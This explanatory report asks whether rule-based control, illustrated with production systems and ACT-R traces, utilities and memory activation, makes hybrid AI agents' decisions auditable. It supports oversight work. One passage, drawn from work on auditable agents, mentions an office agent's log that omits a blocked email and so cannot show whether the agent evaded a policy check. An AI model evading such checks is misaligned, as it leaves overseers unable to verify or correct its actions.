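# Can rule-based control make the decisions of hybrid AI agents auditable?

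## What is a production system, and what does an audit of a decision need?

A production system is a computer program that acts by applying if-then rules, one at a time, to the contents of a memory. Psychologists use production systems to model human thinking, and engineers have used them to build expert systems, which apply a specialist's knowledge in a field such as medicine or chemistry. Every action comes from a rule that a person can read, which appeals to anyone who has to find out afterwards why a machine acted as it did. In most AI agents now in use, trained neural networks choose the actions, and there is no list of rules to consult. Some designers therefore add a layer of rules to control the networks. Whether the combination is easier to audit than a network alone depends on how each part reaches a decision and on what an auditor needs to know.

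### Memory, rules and the cycle

*The Origin of Rule-Based Systems in AI*, a 1977 survey by Davis and King, divides a production system into three parts. The working memory, which they call the data base, holds symbols that describe the current situation. The production rules each pair a condition, which is a pattern in the memory, with an action that changes the memory or the outside world. The interpreter matches the conditions against the memory, selects one of the matching rules, carries out its action, and repeats the cycle with the changed memory. No rule calls another. A rule can influence a later one only through what it leaves in the memory, which holds all of the program's state. So in the pure design, the rule set and a copy of the memory at each cycle form a complete record of what the next choice depended on.

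The idea is older than AI. The logician Emil Post invented systems for rewriting strings of symbols and named them production systems, as *The prehistory of generative grammar and Chomsky’s debt to Emil Post* recounts. A rule of this kind turns a string XYZ into XWZ. Sumers, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents*, trace the line from Post's 1943 proposal to Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who wanted a formalism for human problem solving and replaced the strings with tests on an agent's goals and surroundings. Newell and Simon's 1972 book *Human Problem Solving* has a thermostat as an example. Three rules adapted from it are enough to show the cycle:

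- FROST: if the temperature is below 32°F and memory holds no repair call, then call for repairs, record the call, and switch on the electric heater.
- COLD: if the temperature is below 70°F and the furnace is off, then turn on the furnace.
- HOT: if the temperature is above 72°F and the furnace is on, then turn off the furnace.

Suppose the room is at 30°F with the furnace off, and the interpreter always takes the matching rule that stands highest in the list. FROST and COLD both match. The rules that match at a given moment form the conflict set, and choosing among them is conflict resolution. FROST stands higher, so it fires. On the next cycle the room is still at 30°F, but memory now holds a repair call, so FROST no longer matches and COLD fires. After that nothing matches and the program waits. The stored record of these steps is a decision trace:

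| Cycle | Memory before the choice | Conflict set | Rule fired | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30°F, furnace off, no repair call | FROST, COLD | FROST | Repair call recorded, heater on |
| 2 | 30°F, furnace off, heater on, repair call | COLD | COLD | Furnace on |
| 3 | 30°F, furnace on, heater on, repair call | empty | none | none |

List order is a crude way to resolve a conflict. In *Stances*, an introduction to production systems, Schunn and Klahr describe interpreters that prefer the rule whose condition concerns the newest items in memory, the rule with the most conditions, or the rule that has most often led to success. In their example, a reader hears someone shout "Fire!" The rules for looking around now match as well as the rules for continuing to read, so the interpreter has to choose between them. *From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents* (2026) describes how this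 choice is made in ACT-R, a widely used computer model of human thought. Its rules read small stores called buffers, and each rule has a number, called its utility, that determines which of the matching rules fires.

### Learned policies and hybrid agents

A learned policy also maps situations to actions. Training stores the mapping in the weights of a neural network, with no separate rule for each action. The simplest such network, the perceptron, outputs 1 when

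w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ > θ

and 0 otherwise, where the x's are the inputs, the w's are the weights and θ is a threshold. A perceptron thermostat could take the temperature and the state of the furnace as inputs and turn on the furnace whenever the output is 1. With two inputs, anyone can still work out what the weights do.

Tracing a computation explains less when the system is large. Creel, in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, grants that a person with the inputs and the weights could follow the response of each of a network's thousands of neurons and so predict its output, but would still not know why the network gave that answer or how much each neuron contributed to it. All the numbers are available, but none of them stands for a reason such as "the furnace was off". A language model has billions of weights and, as Sumers and colleagues point out, samples its output from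 a probability distribution, so the same prompt can lead to different actions on different runs.

Designers accept these drawbacks because rules have drawbacks too. Someone has to write many rules in advance for a production system, and it works only where logical statements can describe the situation. A language model can take in almost any text. A hybrid agent tries to get the benefits of both by combining a rule layer with one or more learned components. The rule layer is the set of explicit rules that select, write or check the agent's actions, and learned components are parts whose behaviour comes from trained weights. In a hybrid thermostat, an image classifier might process a camera picture and put "room occupied" into working memory for the rules to use. *GURU* (2026), a more ambitious system, automates engineering work and operations. Its language models translate what a person wants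 into structured records, which explicit rules then check. The language models make no consequential engineering or operating decisions.

### Five questions for an auditor

An auditor usually arrives after the event and did not build the agent. Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, distinguish auditing, which is the work of reconstructing what happened, from auditability, which is a property of the system: it produces and preserves enough trustworthy evidence for that work. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) has a similar standard, under which authorised parties must be able to reconstruct and verify an agent's decisions and actions both during a run and after it. For a single decision, auditability comes down to whether an outsider can answer five questions from the record:

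1. What did the agent do, and in what recorded state?
2. What produced the action, so that changing it would have changed the action?
3. Why this action and not an available alternative?
4. Were the recorded facts true of the world?
5. Was the rule right, and who authorised it?

It is easy to mistake an answer to one of these questions for an answer to all of them. Suppose a tenant complains that the furnace came on at six in the morning, when the flat was already warm. The thermostat's trace has an entry for that time: 64°F, furnace off, COLD fired, furnace on. The entry shows the auditor what the thermostat did and the state it recorded. Four faults are still possible, and any of them can occur without the others. An old timer on the furnace may also switch it on at six every day, whatever the rules do. Deleting COLD would then have changed nothing, so the trace would not be faithful, because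 a faithful trace identifies what actually produced the action, so that changing it would change the action. Another rule might have used the cheaper electric heater, but the trace lists only the rule that fired, so it does not show whether the other rule matched and lost. The sensor may sit in a draught, in a room that was really at 75°F. Or a contractor may have raised the threshold from 66°F to 70°F last winter without the landlord's agreement.

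Real logs tend to leave out the alternatives. Nian and colleagues describe an office agent that queries customer records and then sends an email. The log has both actions, but it lacks the agent's first attempt at a different email, the policy check that blocked it, and the human approval of the second version. Without those entries, an auditor cannot tell an ordinary run from one in which the agent evaded the policy check. The paper proves that if a policy depends on a field that no relevant log entry contains, nobody can decide from the log whether the agent complied, however many other events it holds. The Singapore guidance therefore recommends that developers log rejected plans along with inputs, tool calls and outputs. They have to record these as they occur. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with persistent memory, states that when an agent does not store the origins of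 its information as it acts, an auditor can inspect only the current contents of memory and must guess which item led to a past action.

Nian and colleagues propose five auditor's questions of their own: what happened, in what context, whether compliance is decidable, who was responsible, and whether the evidence is trustworthy. The last question is about tampering, not about whether the recorded facts are true. Their scale runs from logs that anyone can alter unnoticed to digitally signed ones. A signature can show that nobody changed "64°F" after the thermostat recorded it, even if the room was actually at 75°F. Protection against tampering is better seen as a precondition for answering any of the five earlier questions, since a forged trace is useless for all of them.

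### Transparency and traceability

Older work on transparency mostly evaluates whole programs, whereas an audit examines one decision. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) proposed two tests that researchers still use. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), for example, classifies its models by them. A model is simulatable if a person can take its inputs and parameters and, in reasonable time, step through every calculation that leads to the output. It is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. The three thermostat rules pass both tests, but three thousand rules would probably fail the first. Lipton concludes that rule-based systems are not intrinsically interpretable, since an unwieldy list of rules can be less transparent than a compact neural network.

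Even a short list of rules can be hard to read. Davis and King reproduce a five-rule production system for adding two single digits, a task that takes a five-line loop in an ordinary programming language. One rule's condition amounts to "N has a value and nothing has mentioned NN yet", and its only purpose is to make the program initialise NN once. The program also writes seven new rules for itself while adding 4 and 2. A milder example is the clause about the repair call in FROST's condition, which stops the thermostat from phoning the repair firm on every cycle until the room thaws. A reader has to work that out from how the interpreter runs, because the rule does not explain it.

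For an audit, the size of the whole rule set may matter less than Lipton's conclusion suggests. Lipton observes that a large model may need only a short calculation to produce an output. For example, a decision tree may have an enormous number of branches while each decision follows a short path through them. The trace of one decision can likewise be short when the rule set is huge, and an auditor can follow it without mastering the other rules. Creel would not call such a program transparent, because the path may just happen to be a simple one. This objection seems right, and it matters most for the question about alternatives, which concerns rules that did not fire.

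Creel separates three kinds of knowledge about a program. Functional transparency is knowing which algorithm it follows, structural transparency is knowing how the code carries out that algorithm, and run transparency is knowing what happened on one occasion, with particular hardware and data. A person can have any one of them without the others. A decision trace gives at least some run transparency. Creel illustrates the need for run transparency with the risk scores that courts use to predict whether a defendant will offend again. Many of these scores draw on the number of past arrests. Where the police are more likely to arrest people of one race for the same crimes, the scores reflect that bias, and nobody can find it without knowing how the data came about, even by studying the algorithm or the code. The example also complicates the question about true facts, because a record can be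 accurate about arrests and still mislead about crime.

The discussion so far has not covered who authorised a rule. Joshua Kroll's *Outlining Traceability* (2021) holds that traceability requires establishing how a system worked and also how people created it and for what purpose. Writers on agents often use the word more narrowly. *Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw* (2026), a study of an agent that reads files and operates tools, defines traceability as being able to reconstruct the inputs, intermediate decisions, memory use and tool calls behind an action. The contractor's 70°F threshold is traceable by that definition. Kroll's definition also requires what one can call rule provenance, a record of who or what wrote the rule, from what evidence, and who approved it. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) also takes the wider view, linking outcomes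 to design choices, data and responsible parties, and notes that European law already requires automatic logging in high-risk systems.

Azarang (2026), in *From Traceability to Justifiability*, requires that an approval cover the system actually deployed, come from someone entitled to give it, and fall in the right order relative to the evidence. In one case that Azarang describes, an automated release process approved an AI system based on fourteen evidence records, all of which left the field for the tested system's identity empty. Azarang also reviewed the documentation of 47 platforms for releasing software and AI systems, and found none that by default recorded a fingerprint computed from the model version, instructions, tools and settings that determine how an agent behaves. An organisation can therefore hold a signed approval and be unable to prove which version of the agent it covers.

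### The thesis, and the case for and against it

This report examines the thesis that an agent whose learned components work under explicit rules is easier to audit than an agent whose decisions come from a learned policy alone. "Easier" means that an outsider can answer more of the five questions, or answer them more reliably. *Trustworthy Orchestration Artificial Intelligence by the Ten Criteria with Control-Plane Governance* (2025) turns this thesis into a design requirement that symbolic layers mediate and validate what learned models produce, so that the models do not act as "uncontrolled black boxes".

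One advantage of rule-based control is that a rule can both cause an action and explain it. Davis and King argue that stating the rule should be enough to explain a single action of a production system, provided that the rule contains all the context it needs. With a learned policy, someone has to construct the explanation separately and check that it matches what the network did. Explicit control also makes complete records practical. *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (2026) describes a design in which a controlling component, the meta-agent, accepts or refuses every proposal from its subagents and writes exactly one log entry for each. For a refusal, the entry gives the condition that the proposal would have broken. For an acceptance, it gives the new state and a proof that all the conditions still hold. An auditor can read this log in order with no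 decision missing, and a learned policy has no obvious equivalent.

One objection to the thesis is that the learned component may have made the important decision before any rule fires. Suppose that the classifier in the hybrid thermostat puts "room empty" into working memory, a rule turns off the heat in empty rooms, and someone is asleep in the room. The trace correctly identifies the rule that turned off the heat, and changing that rule would have changed the action. But the mistake is in the classifier's weights, which are as hard to audit as a learned policy, and an auditor who sees an accurate trace may even be less likely to look there. Similarly, the meta-agent's log records why it accepted a proposal, but not why the subagent made that proposal instead of another.

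## How does ACT-R choose one rule at a time, and what does its trace record?

The case for the thesis depends on being able to identify the rule behind each of a program's actions. This is possible in ACT-R (Adaptive Control of Thought–Rational) because it fires a single named rule on every cycle. In its standard form, it contains no trained neural network. John Anderson, Christian Lebiere and colleagues developed it as a theory of human thought that runs as a computer program. In *ACT-R*, Ritter, Tehranchi and Oury (2019) follow its history back to a 1973 model of human memory and describe a typical use, in which a researcher wrote facts and rules for driving a car and connected the program to a driving simulator. After knowledge about dialling a telephone was added, the combined model could predict how dialling affects driving.

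ACT-R was built to model human cognition, not to support audits. Psychologists compare the model's timing, choices and errors with those of people. In *Introduction to ACT-R*, notes for a modelling workshop, Stewart calls it a strong claim that the steps in the model reflect the steps in actual cognition. In psychology, a trace is therefore a hypothesis about how a person thinks, and it may be wrong. When the same program runs as an agent, the trace records the program's own steps, so its accuracy doesn't depend on whether people think that way. But the agent still has the features that make ACT-R resemble people, including random noise in the choice of rules.

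### Modules, buffers and one cycle

ACT-R consists of modules that work in parallel. The declarative module stores facts, the goal module keeps track of the current task, the visual module identifies objects, and the manual module controls simulated hands. Anderson, Bothell and colleagues set out this design in *An Integrated Theory of the Mind* (2004). A central production system holds the rules and responds only to what the modules place in their buffers. Each buffer holds one chunk at a time. A chunk is a small set of named slots with a value in each.

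An invented agent that handles refund claims for a shop can show how this works. Its goal buffer holds a claim with four slots: the amount is 40, the customer has an earlier claim, nobody has requested the refund limit yet, and the decision is empty. Its declarative memory holds the fact that the limit is 50. It has three rules:

- LOOK UP LIMIT: if the claim has no decision and nobody has requested the limit, then request the limit from memory and note the request in the claim.
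- APPROVE SMALL REFUND: if the claim has no decision and its amount is no more than the limit in the retrieval buffer, then write "approved" as the decision.
- REFER REPEAT CLAIM: if the claim has no decision, the customer has an earlier claim and the retrieval buffer holds a limit, then write "referred" as the decision.

An ordinary payment program outside ACT-R pays the money or sends the claim to a person, depending on the decision slot. LOOK UP LIMIT fires first, since the other two rules need a limit in the retrieval buffer. The next cycle goes as follows:

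1. The declarative module finds the limit and places it in the retrieval buffer.
2. The production system compares the condition of every rule with the contents of the buffers.
3. APPROVE SMALL REFUND and REFER REPEAT CLAIM both match, so they form the conflict set.
4. The program adds random noise to the utility of each rule in the conflict set and selects the rule with the highest total.
5. After 50 milliseconds of simulated time the selected rule fires and its actions take effect. Then matching starts again.

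A rule can take three kinds of action: it can change slots of the item in a buffer, clear a buffer, or send a request to a module, as LOOK UP LIMIT does. A request can take time, and other rules may fire before the answer arrives. The 50-millisecond figure is an estimate of the shortest cycle of human thought, and Anderson and colleagues note that work on several other cognitive models led to the same estimate.

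The buffers limit what an auditor has to examine. Suppose the agent's memory also contains a note that this customer once returned stolen goods. The note cannot satisfy or block any rule's condition until a rule requests it and the module delivers it. Establishing that a stored fact had no part in a decision is much harder with a trained network.

Rules can check slightly more than the items in buffers. *Introduction to ACT-R* (2020), a set of notes on the official tutorial, lists tests for whether a buffer is empty, whether its module is busy and whether the last retrieval failed. A stored copy of the state is incomplete without this information.

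### Utility and noise

Since two rules match, their utilities determine the outcome. In the 2004 version, the utility of rule i is

Uᵢ = PᵢG − Cᵢ

where Pᵢ is the estimated probability that choosing the rule will achieve the current goal, G is the value of that goal, and Cᵢ is the expected cost of achieving it. Cost is usually a length of time. Rudin and Duek (2015), in *Subsymbolic Performance of ACT-R*, explain G as the time the program is willing to spend on the goal, so utility is a quantity of time too.

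Suppose the refund agent's goal is to settle the claim, G is 10, and both rules cost 2. Approving a refund settles the claim with probability .8, and referring it does so with probability .7. The utilities are then

- APPROVE SMALL REFUND: .8 × 10 − 2 = 6
- REFER REPEAT CLAIM: .7 × 10 − 2 = 5

Without noise, the agent would approve every such claim. With noise, the rule with the lower utility sometimes comes out on top. Anderson and colleagues give the chance that rule i wins as

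probability of rule i = exp(Uᵢ/t) / Σⱼ exp(Uⱼ/t)

where the sum covers every rule in the conflict set and t sets the amount of noise. In their simulations t is about .5. For the refund agent, APPROVE SMALL REFUND fires with probability exp(12) / (exp(12) + exp(10)), which is .88. The agent therefore refers the claim about one time in eight, although the contents of its buffers are exactly the same.

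The chance of approval depends only on the gap between the utilities relative to the noise. If t falls from .5 to .25, the chance rises to .98, and if t rises to 1, it falls to .73. Doubling the goal's value to 20 doubles the gap and also gives .98. None of these numbers appears in the text of any rule, so someone could change how often the shop treats identical customers differently without editing a rule.

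Psychologists want the noise because people are not consistent either. Anderson and colleagues apply their equations to an experiment in which participants guessed which of two buttons would light up. One button lit up 90% of the time. Always choosing that button would give the most correct guesses, but people in such experiments tend to choose an option about as often as it succeeds. The model would eventually have chosen the likelier button with probability .86. Such variability is hard to justify in an agent that handles refunds, so a designer who uses ACT-R there has good reason to turn the noise off.

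Later versions define utility differently. According to Stewart, when a reward R arrives, every rule that fired recently has its utility adjusted by

U ← U + a(R − d − U)

where d is the time since the rule fired and a is the speed of learning. Utility is now a running estimate of the reward that tends to follow the rule, less the delay. *Utility Learning* (2020), notes on a later unit of the tutorial, describes the noise as a random number from a logistic distribution (a bell-shaped curve) with a mean of 0. The rule with the highest noisy utility still fires.

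The change affects what an auditor can learn from the parameters. Under the 2004 definition, an auditor who sees them can tell that approval had a higher utility because it was more likely to settle the claim at the same cost. Under the later definition, ACT-R stores a single number that combines success, value and delay. Stewart remarks that no strong theory or evidence favours any particular way of learning utilities. A record that gives only "ACT-R" as the decision method is incomplete, because the version and its settings affect which rule is chosen.

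### Why only one rule fires

ACT-R fires only one rule per cycle. Anderson and colleagues contrast it with EPIC, another computer model of human performance, which lets several rules fire in the same cycle. ACT-R took much of its treatment of perception and movement from EPIC. ACT-R's modules work in parallel, but everything that needs a rule has to pass through the central production system in turn. Psychologists call this a serial bottleneck, and they have tested whether people have one by asking them to do two things at once.

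In one such experiment, by Schumacher and colleagues, participants named a low, middle or high tone aloud and pressed a key to match a mark on the left, in the middle or on the right. After practice on each task separately, they took 445 milliseconds on average for the tones and 279 for the marks. When the tone and mark came at the same moment, they were only slightly slower, at 456 and 283. Anderson and colleagues explain this apparent evidence against a bottleneck with a model in which each task needs only one rule. Detecting a tone takes longer than detecting a position, so the two rules are seldom needed at the same time and almost never delay each other.

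The model does predict a delay of up to 50 milliseconds when the two rules are due at once. A later series of experiments found some interference even after long practice. The researchers thought the worst-case delay was most likely 20 to 40 milliseconds, although 50 was possible, and they argued against a bottleneck. Other psychologists used similar data to argue for one. The effects are too small for the evidence to settle whether there is a bottleneck. Anderson and colleagues accept that there is evidence for direct connections between modules that bypass the rules, and that ACT-R may need to include them.

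Firing one rule at a time makes an agent easier to audit, whether or not ACT-R is right about human psychology. Each change that the rules make has one named source and a definite place in the sequence, so an auditor doesn't have to work out the joint effect of two rules changing the memory in the same cycle. Any action that used a direct connection between modules would lose this benefit. For example, if the refund agent's camera were linked directly to the payment program, the agent could move money with no rule in the trace.

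### The trace, line by line

The *ACT-R 6.0 Tutorial* (2011), the official introduction to an earlier release, prints the full trace of a model that counts from 2 to 4. Each line gives the simulated time in seconds, the module that produced the event, and the event. The first three columns below show a trace of the refund agent in the same format. The fourth column adds an explanation that would not be in the output.

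| Time | Module | Event | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000 | Goal | SET-BUFFER-CHUNK GOAL CLAIM-1 | The claim enters the goal buffer |
| 0.000 | Procedural | CONFLICT-RESOLUTION | Matching and selection |
| 0.000 | Procedural | PRODUCTION-SELECTED LOOK-UP-LIMIT | The only rule that matches |
| 0.000 | Procedural | BUFFER-READ-ACTION GOAL | The rule's condition tested this buffer |
| 0.050 | Procedural | PRODUCTION-FIRED LOOK-UP-LIMIT | Its actions take effect |
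| 0.050 | Procedural | MOD-BUFFER-CHUNK GOAL | The claim now shows that a request exists |
| 0.050 | Procedural | MODULE-REQUEST RETRIEVAL | The rule requests the limit |
| 0.050 | Procedural | CLEAR-BUFFER RETRIEVAL | A request empties the buffer |
| 0.050 | Declarative | START-RETRIEVAL | The search of memory begins |
| 0.050 | Procedural | CONFLICT-RESOLUTION | No rule matches |
| 0.100 | Declarative | RETRIEVED-CHUNK LIMIT-1 | The search finds the limit |
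| 0.100 | Declarative | SET-BUFFER-CHUNK RETRIEVAL LIMIT-1 | The limit enters the retrieval buffer |
| 0.100 | Procedural | CONFLICT-RESOLUTION | Two rules match |
| 0.100 | Procedural | PRODUCTION-SELECTED APPROVE-SMALL-REFUND | The winner |
| 0.100 | Procedural | BUFFER-READ-ACTION GOAL | Its condition tested the claim |
| 0.100 | Procedural | BUFFER-READ-ACTION RETRIEVAL | Its condition tested the limit |
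| 0.150 | Procedural | PRODUCTION-FIRED APPROVE-SMALL-REFUND | Its action takes effect |
| 0.150 | Procedural | MOD-BUFFER-CHUNK GOAL | The decision is now "approved" |
| 0.150 | Procedural | CONFLICT-RESOLUTION | No rule matches, and the run ends |

The trace lists each rule that fired and the buffers it tested. It does not contain the amount of 40, the limit of 50, the earlier claim, the word "approved" or the name REFER REPEAT CLAIM. The line for conflict resolution is the same whether no rule, one rule or two rules matched.

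Researchers use such records to account for a model's behaviour moment by moment. Anderson and colleagues modelled people who learned to identify aircraft in a simulated naval radar task. Early in learning, 1,588 milliseconds passed in the model between the goal of pressing one key and the goal of pressing the next. The paper divides this time into stretches of 150, 150, 518, 150 and 620 milliseconds and explains each one. Each 150-millisecond stretch consists of three rules firing one after another. The 518-millisecond stretch includes a memory search that failed after 368 milliseconds, and the last stretch includes 200 milliseconds for understanding a menu label. The researchers estimated the 200 milliseconds because the program does not model how a person understands a word. The record shows when a module delivered its result but not how the module produced it.

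### What the trace can answer

The default trace only partly answers the first audit question (what the agent did and in what recorded state). It identifies the action through the rule, but it lists the items in the buffers by name, without their contents. The software can show the rest through two tools described in the tutorial. The Buffer Viewer displays the item in any buffer, and the Stepper halts the program before each event. When a rule is selected, the Stepper shows the rule's text, variable values and parameters. Both tools are meant for a modeller watching the run, so an auditor who arrives later needs the program to have saved the same information.

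The buffers need to be copied when a rule is selected, because their contents can change before it fires. In the counting model, a rule called STOP is selected at 0.250 seconds, while a request to memory is still pending. At 0.300 seconds the requested fact enters the retrieval buffer, and STOP fires in the next line of the trace. A copy made when STOP fired would contain a fact that was absent when STOP was selected. In a refund agent, the late item could be a fraud warning, and the copy would wrongly suggest that the agent had the warning and ignored it. An auditor can use the event times in the trace to tell whether an item arrived before or after the rule was selected. These times are simulated and counted from the start of the run, so a log of real refunds also needs real dates.

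Modellers can reduce the detail in a trace, and an auditor should check whether they have. The tutorial's second model adds 5 and 2, and its trace leaves out the lines that show which rule was selected, which buffers it tested and which it changed. This makes the order of the rules easier for learners to follow, but an auditor would want the omitted lines.

ACT-R does well on the second question, what produced the action, because the rule in the trace is the instruction that the program carried out. If someone deleted APPROVE SMALL REFUND and ran the same cycle again, REFER REPEAT CLAIM would be the only match and would fire. The trace is faithful in this sense without further testing. Given the buffer contents, an auditor can also work out by hand what other changes would have done. With an amount of 60, approval would not match and the agent would refer the claim. If the customer had no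 earlier claim, referral would not match and approval would be certain. The auditor doesn't have to estimate these effects statistically, as they would with a network.

This holds only inside ACT-R. If a payment program paid every claim regardless of the decision slot, the rule would have no effect on the payment, just as COLD had no effect on the furnace with the old timer.

The default trace does not answer the third question, why this action and not an available alternative. An auditor can recover part of the answer. Matching involves no chance, so anyone with the rules and a complete copy of the buffers can retest each rule and list the conflict set. *Introduction to ACT-R* mentions a "Why not" button, also available as a command, that helps to debug rules that failed to match. Suppose a first-time customer claims 60. Neither approval nor referral matches, and the run ends with no decision.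 A "Why not" query about APPROVE SMALL REFUND would lead the auditor to the comparison with the limit. A "Why not" query would not explain why REFER REPEAT CLAIM did not fire for the original customer, since that rule matched and then lost.

To explain the loss, the auditor needs the utilities at 0.100 seconds. A replay also needs the noise values or the seed, the starting value from which the program generates its random numbers. The seed may also affect retrieval from memory, which is noisy, and the visual module, which picks an object at random when several on a screen fit a request.

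Even a complete record may not justify a decision. On one run in eight, noise might lower approval's utility from 6 to 5.2 and raise referral's from 5 to 5.4, so the agent refers the claim. The auditor can then state exactly why referral won, but a customer who asks why the shop approved an identical claim from someone else would not accept random noise as a reason. On the other seven runs, the agent approves the claim because approval is more likely to settle it. That is a reason, but it concerns efficiency and does not show that the shop's policy favours approval for customers with earlier claims.

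### What an analyst can prove about the rules

Another approach is to ask what the rules could do under any noise. This requires an exact definition of how ACT-R works, which was long missing. Whitehill (2013), in *Understanding ACT-R*, found the official definition spread over many articles and monographs and hard for an outsider to learn. *A Refined Operational Semantics for ACT-R* (2015), by Daniel Gall and Thom Frühwirth, quotes a complaint that important parts of the definition vary from source to source without explanation. Gall and Frühwirth, computer scientists at Ulm University, have tried to supply an exact definition.

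Their definition is an operational semantics, which means a mathematical description of the states that a program can be in and the steps that lead from one state to another. Gall and Frühwirth (2017), in *An Operational Semantics for the Cognitive Architecture ACT-R*, describe a state by four components:

- the store of all items
- the contents of each buffer, with the delay until rules can read them
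- additional information, such as utilities and the internal data of the modules
- the time

A rule matches when the values in its condition agree with the items in the buffers and the delay on those items is zero. A rule therefore cannot match an item that is still delayed, and this was the difference that mattered for the late fraud warning.

The paper then defines two versions. The abstract version leaves out timing and utilities, and treats each matching rule as a possible next step. The refined version adds timing and a method of choosing among the rules. The paper proves that the refined version is sound with respect to the abstract one, meaning that every run the refined version permits is also a run of the abstract version. So if something never happens in any abstract run, it never happens in a refined one, whatever the utilities and the noise. In the refund agent, only APPROVE SMALL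 REFUND can write "approved", and its condition requires an amount no greater than the limit in the buffer, so no run can approve a claim above that limit. With a much larger set of rules, an analyst would want a program to check this.

To make such programs usable, the 2017 paper translates ACT-R rules into Constraint Handling Rules, a programming language based on logic. It proves that the translation is sound and complete, so that the translated program can take exactly the steps that the abstract version allows. In an earlier paper, Gall and Frühwirth, in *Translation of Cognitive Models from ACT-R to Constraint Handling Rules*, list what existing tools for that language can analyse:

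- confluence, which means that the order in which matching rules fire makes no difference to the final result
- operational equivalence, which means that two sets of rules behave alike
- complexity, which is how the amount of computation grows with the size of the task

An auditor could use an equivalence test to check whether a tidied-up set of rules still does what the approved set did. A confluence test addresses the question about alternatives by checking whether the same case always reaches the same outcome, whichever applicable rule fires first. The refund agent is not confluent, because the same claim can end as "approved" or as "referred" and no later rule brings the two outcomes together. The shop could discover this before the agent handled any claims, whereas someone who reads only traces would have to notice that similar customers had received different answers.

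These proofs have limits. The abstract version cannot show that approval is seven times as likely as referral, since it contains no utilities. It also assumes that a request to memory may return any item that fits. If the agent's memory still held an old limit of 30, the analysis would include runs that used that limit, even if the real program almost never retrieved it. The rule format in the 2017 paper only tests whether values are equal, so comparing 40 with 50 would need an extension. The proofs also don't establish that the installed software follows the mathematical definition, and Gall and Frühwirth had to replace their first translation because of errors in the earlier formulations.

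A simpler remedy for the refund agent is to write rules that never match at the same time. *Architectures of Intelligence* (2024), a university course guide that reprints a recent version of the ACT-R tutorial, starts students on models in which at most one rule can match at any time. The shop could do the same by adding "the customer has no earlier claim" to the condition of APPROVE SMALL REFUND. The approval and referral rules could then never match together, so neither utilities nor noise would affect the decision. An auditor would find the reason for a referral in the text of a rule. But the designer has to foresee each conflict, and every added exception makes the conditions longer and harder to read.

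## Is the rule that fired the whole cause of the action?

ACT-R fires one named rule at a time, but utilities also affect which rule it chooses. The program can adjust these and other numbers as it runs, so the refund agent may come to decide the same kind of claim differently from one week to the next. To find out what produced a refund, an auditor therefore has to look at the numbers and where they came from, as well as the rule that fired.

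### Rewards from earlier cases

When utility learning is on, each reward moves the utility of each recently fired rule part of the way towards the reward minus the delay. The learning rate sets how far the utility moves, and its default is .2, according to *Utility Learning*.

Suppose APPROVE SMALL REFUND has a utility of 6 and REFER REPEAT CLAIM has 5, so that with the usual noise the agent approves 88% of claims that fit both rules. It approves one such claim, the payment takes a long time to go through, and the reward left after subtracting the delay is only 1. The utility of approval becomes

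6 + .2 × (1 − 6) = 5

The two rules now have equal values, so the agent is equally likely to apply either one to the next identical claim. After a second reward of 1, the approval rule's value falls to 4.2 and the agent approves only 17% of these claims. The wording of all three rules has not changed. The decision on the next customer's claim depends partly on how long an earlier customer's payment took, but the trace of that decision contains nothing about the earlier customer.

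Even with the noise turned off, two rules with equal utilities still need a tie-break. Gall and Frühwirth (2014), in *Exchanging Conflict Resolution in an Adaptable Implementation of ACT-R*, found that ACT-R uses the order of the rules in the source code. The developers had not documented this, and versions 5.0 and 6.0 break ties differently. A programmer who reordered the rules in the refund agent's file could therefore turn approvals into referrals without changing any rule.

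Gall and Frühwirth also ran a small experiment that shows how much the history matters. Their program played rock, paper, scissors with one rule for each move, equal starting utilities and no noise. Against an opponent who always played rock, paper ended with a utility of 1.87 after 20 rounds, while rock had 0 and scissors −.02. Another opponent mixed rock and paper, and in a series where this opponent played paper three-quarters of the time, scissors ended with the highest utility, 1.329. With the older way of calculating utility, the program never learned to beat the opponent who always played rock. It played rock first because of the order of the rules, and because a draw changed no utilities, it played rock again in every round. A trace would correctly name the rule for rock each time, but the program chose that rule because of its position in the file.

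Even more of the control can depend on learned numbers. Brasoveanu and Dotlačil (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning for Production-based Cognitive Models*, started with four ACT-R rules for judging whether a string of letters is a word. They deleted the conditions that told each rule which stage of the task it belonged to, and let a learning algorithm learn when to fire each rule. The algorithm stored a value for each combination of state and rule in a table. On the shortest task, it found the right sequence after about 5,000 practice runs, and the order of the steps was then encoded in the table instead of the rules.

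The table was still readable. Only eight states had nonzero values, and Brasoveanu and Dotlačil checked the preferred action in each. The handwritten rule for ending the task could fire in only one stage, but the table also selects it in another. They count this as correct behaviour, though nobody could have predicted it from the original rule. They kept the table small by leaving out parts of the program's state. They mention neural networks as a way to handle more, but an auditor could not go through a network state by state in the same way.

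### Which fact comes back from memory

Numbers also determine which facts reach the buffers. Every fact in ACT-R's declarative memory has an activation, and when several facts fit a request, the most active one usually comes back. The part of activation that depends on past use is

B = ln(Σⱼ tⱼ^−0.5)

where tⱼ is the time in seconds since the j-th use of the fact. Frequent use raises B, and B falls as the uses recede into the past. Anderson and colleagues base the equation on research into how well the past occurrences of an item predict that someone will need it again. A second part of activation reflects the current context. It can be ignored here, on the assumption that it is the same for both of the facts in the next example.

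Suppose the shop lowers its refund limit from 50 to 30, and someone adds the new limit to the agent's memory without removing the old one. Their activations might be:

- old limit of 50, used four times, each about 100 seconds ago: ln(4 × 100^−0.5) = ln .4 = −.92
- new limit of 30, used once, 25 seconds ago: ln(25^−0.5) = ln .2 = −1.61

The agent retrieves the old limit instead of the new one, so a claim for 40 matches APPROVE SMALL REFUND, which it would not have done under the new limit. The rule is correct and fires as written, but on an outdated fact. The trace lists the retrieved item, so a careful auditor may notice the mistake, but it does not show that memory also held a newer limit.

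In this example, the new limit is ahead only for the first five seconds after it enters memory. After that the old limit leads, and the gap widens because the difference in age matters less and less, while the old limit has still been used four times and the new one only once. Each further use of the old limit strengthens it again. The old limit won't disappear by itself either. Laird (2022) notes in *An Analysis and Comparison of ACT-R and Soar* that neither of these production systems has an explicit mechanism for forgetting stored facts.

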